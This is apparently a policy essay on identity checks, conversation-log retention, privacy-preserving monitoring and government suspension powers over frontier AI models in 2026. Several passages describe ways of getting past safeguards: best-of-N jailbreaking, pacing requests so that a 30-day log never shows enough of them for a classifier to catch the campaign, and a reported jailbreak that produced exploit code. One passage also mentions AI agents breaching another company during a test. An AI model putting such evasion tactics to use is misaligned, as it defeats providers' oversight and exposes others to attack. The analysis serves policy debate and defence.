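In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, the vendor that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, on an open server. The files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the files were front-end code that already runs on every user's device, and that the company didn't consider the exposure a major vulnerability. He also said that clients choose which checks they need.

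No customer's passport appears to have leaked, so this wasn't a breach like the one at IDScan.net. But it showed that a vendor can find out much more than whether a face matches a photo. An AI company should therefore publish which of the available checks it has bought. In their November letter to Persona and four other companies, the lawmakers asked what data the companies collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. The answers are due by 5 January 2027.

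Other vendors have been careless in simpler ways. AU10TIX, which verified users for TikTok, Uber and X, left a set of administrator credentials online for more than a year, according to 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses*. Even a company with strong security can be tricked into handing over data. The Paypers' *IDScan admits to 150 mln people data breach* reports that the financial company Revolut gave client information to an impostor who sent requests from what looked like a genuine government email address.

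### Thirty days of conversations

A provider can delete a passport scan after checking it, but it may need old conversations to recognise misuse. Many business customers, however, have had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs after answering. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days, including for customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers' terms didn't change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

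Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. These include espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Stored conversations also let a provider that discovers a new attack technique check who else has used it and fix the weakness it exploits.

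These are good reasons for keeping logs, but they don't all require 30 days. An attacker can try hundreds of variations in an hour, and one day's logs would reveal it. Slow campaigns are a better argument for 30 days. Suppose a classifier needs ten related requests to recognise a campaign, and an attacker sends one a day. A provider with 30 days of logs can spot the attacker on the tenth day, while one with seven days of logs never will. But an attacker who knows the logs last 30 days can send a request every four days, so that they never contain more than eight. The 30-day window therefore slows patient attackers but doesn't stop them. Anthropic doesn't explain why 14 days, say, would be too few.

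By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after software has flagged it, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, because many of them have to tell their own customers about every new company that holds their data and then amend their contracts. OpenAI saw an opportunity and said on 19 August that it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic softened its rule less than three months after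 introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose to leave the logs with the customer and send software to inspect them. Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What the provider's staff can see after an alert |
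|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud company that resells the model | The flagged conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's own cloud account | No conversations; the customer reviews the alert |
| OpenAI's default for developers | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Logged content |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | On storage the customer controls | The alert's category and severity |

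Anthropic's 30-day retention default still applied in November and by then also covered versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can have zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models for their internal business applications until the new system is ready, and that Anthropic can withdraw it. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to end ZDR on particular models for particular customers after written notice. In cases of severe risk, OpenAI may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the contract says.

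Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions stolen login details as an example. But a customer responsible for the misuse, such as a shell company like the one Anthropic says MiniMax used, could ignore the alert and delete the logs. Anthropic's filters would still block some requests as they arrived, but these schemes are safe only for customers whose identity and ownership the provider has checked carefully. Keeping conversations more private may therefore require customers to disclose more about who they are.

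OpenAI can act against a customer based on an alert, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is right, and most alerts about ordinary users will be wrong. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This is a reasonable option for a bank with a compliance department, but it is harder for a two-person start-up that has promised its clients never to share anything.

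### Target lists and silent researchers

The Cato Institute objects that conversation logs would become a "honeypot", a single searchable collection showing which firms are testing which systems and where the weak points are. An intruder or a dishonest employee could use it as a list of targets. This is a real danger, especially for restricted cyber tools, because their users mostly discuss such tests and weak points.

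The Cato Institute is less convincing when it says that such a list would exist only because the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to keep logs for 30 days without being required to. A law could shrink the collection by setting a maximum retention period as well as a minimum. The institute fears that regulators will move towards the five years for which American banks must keep records. Five years of logs would contain about 60 times as many conversations as 30 days. Many of the oldest weaknesses would have been fixed by then, but the personal details would still be harmful.

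If logs stay in each customer's cloud account instead of one central collection, a thief would have to break into thousands of accounts to steal them all. The monitoring software still has access to the logs in every account, however, so anyone who took control of it could perhaps read all of them.

The institute also argues that logging discourages legitimate work. Security researchers, academics and journalists ask how attacks work so they can explain or prevent them. If a government might read their questions, some will stop asking or switch to foreign and open-weight models. Studies of older technologies support this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. The economist Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews,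 a privacy campaigner, found a smaller drop in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Those people were reacting to front-page news about spies. A 30-day log that few customers have heard of may deter fewer people, although people also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into an encyclopaedia. The effect probably depends more on who can read the logs than on whether they exist. Researchers have some reason to keep asking questions if a provider promises that only software will read unflagged conversations and lets an outside auditor confirm this.

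### European law

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in 2024 that customer checks at cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a provider must be able to justify the one it chooses.

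The GDPR doesn't forbid KYC, and European law requires banks to identify their customers and keep the records for five years after a customer leaves. But under the GDPR, a legal duty is grounds for collecting personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American rule wouldn't count. A provider that checked Europeans' identities to comply with a US rule would need other grounds, usually that its legitimate interest in security outweighs the customer's interest in privacy. It could probably justify checks on users of a restricted cyber tool this way, but would struggle to justify them for someone who wants help with an email.

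Face matching is harder to justify because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person, and companies typically need explicit consent to use it. Consent means little if the only alternative is losing the service, so a provider should offer another way to verify identity. German banks, for example, have long let new customers show their passports to a clerk at a post office.

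Storing data in Europe can also conflict with keeping safety logs. According to OpenAI's documentation, a developer who wants to keep data in Europe must first get approval for one of the arrangements that limit abuse logs. If an American law required providers to keep readable logs for a month, these customers could lose terms their products depend on.

### Which protections work today

| Protection | Status in late 2026 |
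|---|---|
| A vendor that passes on only yes or no | In use, mainly for age checks |
| Digital credentials that prove one fact | Early use for age checks |
| Analysis of grouped conversations | In use at Anthropic |
| Monitoring inside confidential hardware | Early use and research |
| Logs in the customer's custody | Being introduced by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Deletion dates | In use, with exceptions |

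**Yes-or-no checks.** If a vendor reports only whether a customer passed, the AI company has no passport copies that could be stolen. The vendor still has them, and one that serves hundreds of companies is a bigger target than any of them. Vladimir Arlazarov, who runs a company that sells document-reading software, wants the check to happen on the customer's own phone or computer so that the vendor never receives a copy. His *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* notes that IDScan.net held well-known security certifications before its breach. However, a criminal can alter the software on his own phone to report a pass. The chip in a modern passport helps because its data carries a digital signature from the issuing country, but a company that never receives the data has to rely on the phone to check it.

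Digital credentials can let a provider check a fact about a customer without collecting a copy of their ID. A government signs facts about a person, such as their age and nationality, and stores them on the person's phone. The phone can then use a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid signature on "over 18" without revealing anything else. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the IDScan.net breach strengthens the case for such credentials. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its phone wallet in 2025, and EU law requires member states to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driving licences.

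A proof of age doesn't let a provider recognise someone it has banned. Some designs add a code that stays the same each time a person visits one provider but differs between providers. A provider could then enforce a ban without learning the person's name, and two providers couldn't use the codes to compare customers. But investigators would have no name after an attack unless the government that issued the credential could trace the code. This trade-off is attractive for ordinary accounts, but a provider needs to know a customer's name and employer anyway before giving them access to the strongest cyber tools.

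**Grouped conversations.** In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool in which a model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a certain size. Anthropic said it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The minimum group size protects individuals but also hides a lone attacker, so the method is much better suited to finding large copying networks than someone planning a shooting.

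A chip built for confidential computing hides data from the machine's owner and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A customer's computer can compare that fingerprint with the one for a monitoring program that outside reviewers have approved, and release the key to the logs only if the two match. The program then reads the conversations inside the chip and sends out only an alert.

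The privacy of such a system depends on what the program is allowed to check for. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, so a provider that could change the program freely could learn almost anything about a customer from a series of alerts. Requiring approval for each change would prevent this, but it would delay an urgent update against a new attack. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining difficulties and calls the whole subject an open area of exploration.

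**Separate custody.** A provider can leave identity documents with a vendor, keep the conversations itself, and link them only through a random code. Neither company alone can then match a name to a conversation. The provider could also lock the list of codes with a key divided among three senior people, any two of whom can open it. The rules for opening the list must allow quick access, and someone must be on call at night, in case there is a credible threat to someone's life.

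A provider that deletes passport scans can still recognise people it has banned by keeping a hash (a scrambled version) of their document numbers. An ordinary hash can be reversed by trying every possible number. A California licence number, for example, is a letter followed by seven digits, which allows 260 million combinations, and a modern graphics card could hash them all and find the match in under a second. The provider therefore needs a hash that uses a secret key, and it has to store the key separately from the hashes.

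A court can also require a provider to keep data past its published deletion date. In May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to preserve new conversations until that September. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

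## Government power over a few providers, and limits on it

A judge issued the preservation order against OpenAI in open court, in a dispute between two companies. A government that wants to use a provider's checks for its own purposes can act faster and less publicly. It can demand the name of whoever asked a model about some subject, or tell the provider to cut off a person, a company or everyone from a particular country, and it can do either by phone. A provider that needs government contracts, export licences or goodwill for its next release will find it hard to refuse, and the customer may never learn why the account stopped working.

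Governments could try all of this before anyone proposed customer checks, but checks make it much easier to direct such orders at particular customers. If a service doesn't know who its customers are, an official who wants to exclude one group has to exclude everyone, as happened in the United States in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted cyber defence partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic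 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The department used its power over exports. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of this power against a particular frontier model.

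The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a broader fear in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. A ban on foreigners addresses that fear better than it addresses the problem Amazon found, since an American criminal can use the same prompts.

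Anthropic objected that the finding was trivial because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so the government's standard would stop all new releases if applied to everyone. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

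The objection about the danger is harder to assess than the one about the procedure, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an incentive to play the problem down, while the government has not published its evidence. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Nothing public shows that the June order was a punishment, but outsiders can't rule that out because the order came without reasons.

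### The terms of the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to approved American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Digital Policy Alert lists the directive as revoked that day. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, 18 days after losing it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

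Anthropic made promises as well as technical changes. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, the company agreed to work with the government on releases of future models and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity". Anthropic publicly described a narrower reporting commitment, to notify officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also said it would give the government early access to new models, advance copies of threat reports and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

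The difference between the two versions matters to customers because no statute defines "any malicious activity", which could include a teenager trying to cheat a game company. While its two best models were under an export ban, Anthropic appears to have accepted a broader reporting duty than Canada's Bill C-34 would impose. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

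At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing, only to "the government picking the customers". The government published no order, and a request of this kind has no legal text for a court to review.

### What nationality checks would have changed

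If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, Americans could have kept using both models, and a hospital in Ohio would not have lost its coding assistant because of a concern about foreign spies. This is a real argument for customer checks, because a precise order harms fewer people it isn't aimed at.

The damage was also a reason to end the order quickly. American developers lost their tools, and they work for companies with influence in Washington. An order that affected only foreigners would probably have lasted longer than 18 days, because foreigners can't vote in American elections and those living abroad can hardly sue in American courts. Officials might also issue such orders more readily if they knew that few Americans would notice.

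Companies are already preparing for another order. Greenberg Traurig advises those that use advanced models to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and whether those users can reach a model indirectly through a company tool. Anthropic's checks could not show the nationality of people who use Claude through another company's program. A nationality rule would therefore require every employer and application builder to check identities, and the resulting lists would make the next order easier to obey.

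A government's power to make a provider sort its customers by nationality depends partly on what the provider records. An American driving licence generally shows a name, an age and an address but not citizenship, while a passport does show citizenship. A provider that accepts either document and keeps only the result of the check can't sort its customers this way immediately. It would have to ask them all again, which takes weeks and can't be done in secret.

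### Real names in China

China deliberately links identity checks to state access. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that offer internet access, phone lines, messaging or online publishing to collect users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. Since December 2019, people buying a new mobile number have also needed a face scan, so for most services a confirmed phone number is enough to identify the user.

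Two later sets of rules apply this to AI. Since January 2023, services that generate text, images, audio or video have had to verify users by phone number, identity card number or similar means, and may not let unverified users publish. Under the generative AI rules of August 2023, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. Their April 2023 draft repeated the real-name requirement. The final version dropped that clause, but the older rules still apply.

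The Cybersecurity Law also obliges companies to keep network logs for at least six months and to give technical help to the police and the state security service. Chinese law restricts what companies may do with users' data, and the generative AI rules forbid them to keep identifiable prompts unlawfully. These provisions protect people from companies much better than from the state, because the security agencies don't need permission from an independent court.

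China's national online identity service, which opened in July 2025 and is officially voluntary, gives users a code to show to websites in place of a name and identity number. Websites learn less about the user, but the Ministry of Public Security helps run the service and can tell whose code it is. The service otherwise resembles the digital credentials now used for some age checks.

Real-name registration hasn't given Chinese authorities complete control over AI use. The transfer stations still sell access to Claude, even though many buyers pay from WeChat accounts tied to verified identities. The state could use the payment records if it decided to pursue the buyers.

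### How American agencies get customer records

American agencies usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which asks for more justification as the records become more revealing.

| What the agency wants | What it generally needs | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times | A subpoena | Often a prosecutor or the agency itself |
| Other records, such as detailed usage logs | A court order based on specific facts | A judge |
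| The text of conversations | A warrant based on probable cause | A judge |

The Act's text lets the government obtain some stored messages without a warrant, but providers have generally insisted on one since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that emails deserve full constitutional protection. Congress wrote the law for email and data storage, and courts haven't settled exactly how it applies to chatbots. The Act may not cover a passport scan held by a verification vendor. In that case a subpoena could be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in records their bank keeps about them.

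The Act treats a name as less sensitive than a conversation. That makes sense when investigators have a suspect and want the suspect's messages, but with AI they may already have the messages and need to find out who wrote them. In October 2025, Forbes reported that federal agents had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the person behind particular ChatGPT prompts, and described it as the first known warrant of its kind. The agents were investigating a child abuse website, and their suspect had mentioned the prompts to an undercover officer. Few people would object in that case, but investigators could use the same method to find everyone who asked how to avoid immigration checkpoints. The method works much better when the provider has verified every user's name.

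The FBI can also demand basic subscriber information without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter, which usually bars the company from telling the customer. A separate court that meets in secret handles foreign intelligence surveillance. American law also covers data that American companies store abroad, so keeping the logs in Paris doesn't protect a French customer of an American provider.

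### When a company searches for the state

A duty to report customers could also make a company an arm of the government. The Cato Institute notes that American bank-reporting law lets the Treasury designate a bank as an "agent of the United States Government", and it fears that broad customer checks would quietly deputise AI developers too. That clause covers only banks that receive reports on the Treasury's behalf, but the underlying concern is sound, and prosecutors as well as civil libertarians should worry about its practical side.

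The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. But when a company searches because the government requires or strongly encourages it, a court may treat the search as the government's own. The Supreme Court did so in 1989 for railways that tested workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules, even where the rules only permitted the tests. If courts treated compulsory scanning of AI conversations the same way, they might exclude evidence it produced without a warrant.

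Congress avoided this problem with images of child sexual abuse. The law requires providers to report images they know about but expressly does not require them to search. Courts have mostly accepted the resulting evidence because the companies chose to search. Requiring providers to report a credible threat that a reviewer has already found would fit this model, but requiring them to scan every conversation would not and could let the most dangerous defendants challenge the evidence against them.

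### Exclusion by the providers

Providers can also misuse the checks on their own, by refusing service to a rival. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming software. Anthropic openly made that decision for commercial reasons. If the law required providers to refuse risky customers, a provider could justify the same decision with a safety reason that no outsider could check.

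Mistaken refusals do more harm when companies share them. Suppose ten million people apply to three providers, and each provider wrongly turns away 1 percent. If the mistakes are unrelated, about ten people lose access to all three. If each provider also refuses anyone the others have refused, nearly 300,000 lose access to all three. The real situation is already somewhere in between, because OpenAI and Anthropic use the same verification vendor. Banks have produced a similar result by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that were too much trouble to check.

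The June case shows another way government scrutiny can favour large companies. Anthropic could offer dedicated staff, computing power for official tests and a classifier built in two weeks. A developer with 30 employees might have had equally good arguments against the order but nothing to bargain with.

### Three versions of a suspension power

Several proposals before Congress in 2026 would create a legal power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give the power to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anthropic's draft, which Politico reported on 16 October and CNA summarised, would give it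 to a federal judge.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already occurred, with or without harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
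| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None | Not reported |
| Company's challenge | Hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts | Petition to the Secretary, then an appeal court | Before the judge |
| Other agencies | Barred from restricting models on the same grounds | Not barred | Barred from suspending models |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day | Not reported |

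The Kill Switch Act has the loosest trigger. One kind of incident involves at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but others require no harm, such as a model concealing an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, began during such a test.

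It is also the only one of the three known to mention individual customers. After an incident, the Secretary could order a provider to suspend any account or user the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of another incident, or merely of breaking the law or the service's terms. The company would have to tell affected users where practical, but only the company could challenge the order, by petitioning the Secretary or going to court. Few companies would do that for a customer who pays $20 a month, and the order would stay in force during any challenge.

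Safety groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, said the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). There is a strong case for letting someone shut down a model that is attacking hospitals, but doing so doesn't require a power over individual accounts, which the provider can already suspend.

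The FRONTIER Act's definitions would have changed the argument in June. The bill counts help with weapons or cyberattacks only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available, so the central question would have been whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, which both sides could have tested. But the bill is the exclusive route only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could cite concern about foreign military users instead and issue the same export order again. Anthropic's draft bars other agencies more broadly, though officials might argue that excluding foreigners doesn't "suspend" a model. Congress could also strengthen the export route by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which appears to cover finished AI services.

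Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft seems to protect better against arbitrary orders, because the government has to convince a judge before acting. Anthropic would benefit directly from that protection, having just received such an order.

None of the three had become law at the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and possibly a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte.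 The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, but the new text hadn't appeared. Nobody seems to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

Bills that don't pass by early January lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will be in the House leadership. They will still lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September and described talk of AI destroying the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

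### How the safeguards would hold up

Requiring a judge's approval first would probably have been the most effective limit in June. The Commerce Department would have had to write down what Fable could do that other models couldn't, even though judges tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when they hear only its side. Courts can rule within hours in an emergency, and a statute could let an order stand for three days while a judge considers it. An agency should also need a judge's approval for any demand for customer records that would link a verified name to a conversation, whether it already has the name or the conversation.

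Limiting the purposes for which the government can use its power matters more for records than for suspensions. A list of verified foreigners who use AI would interest immigration officers, and a list of businesses with heavy usage would interest the tax authorities. A statute can restrict the use of identity records to investigations of serious misuse, but it needs a penalty for violations, such as a rule that courts won't admit evidence obtained for another purpose.

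Several providers publish counts of government demands, and a large jump would alert journalists and legislators. But the counts can mislead. The June order cut off every user of two models but would appear as one demand, so providers should also publish how many accounts each kind of demand affects. Federal law lets companies report national security letters only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a company that received none can publish the same figure as one that received 400.

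Telling customers that the government has obtained their records lets them challenge mistakes, but it can also warn a suspect. Wiretap law delays notice until the investigation no longer needs secrecy, and the same rule could apply to AI records. Customers whom the government has cut off already know it, but they need to know why and to have their own right to appeal, since the provider may have no interest in appealing.

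An expiry date wouldn't have helped in June, because the order lasted 18 days and the FRONTIER Act's limit is 45. A provisional order followed by a final one could run for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. Expiry dates are more useful against orders that nobody powerful is trying to end, as would be the case with an order that excluded only foreigners.

All these safeguards apply to formal orders, so a quiet, informal request, like the one that limited the launch of GPT-5.6, avoids them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a New York regulator couldn't use her power over insurers to punish a gun-rights group for its views, but that group had the regulator's public letters as evidence. Someone who loses an AI account after a phone call between an official and a provider would have no such record to show a court. Providers could be required to log every government request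 about a customer or a release, including spoken ones, and to open the log to an outside auditor. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would examine how a developer manages its own risks, and they would need a wider mandate to examine government requests too.
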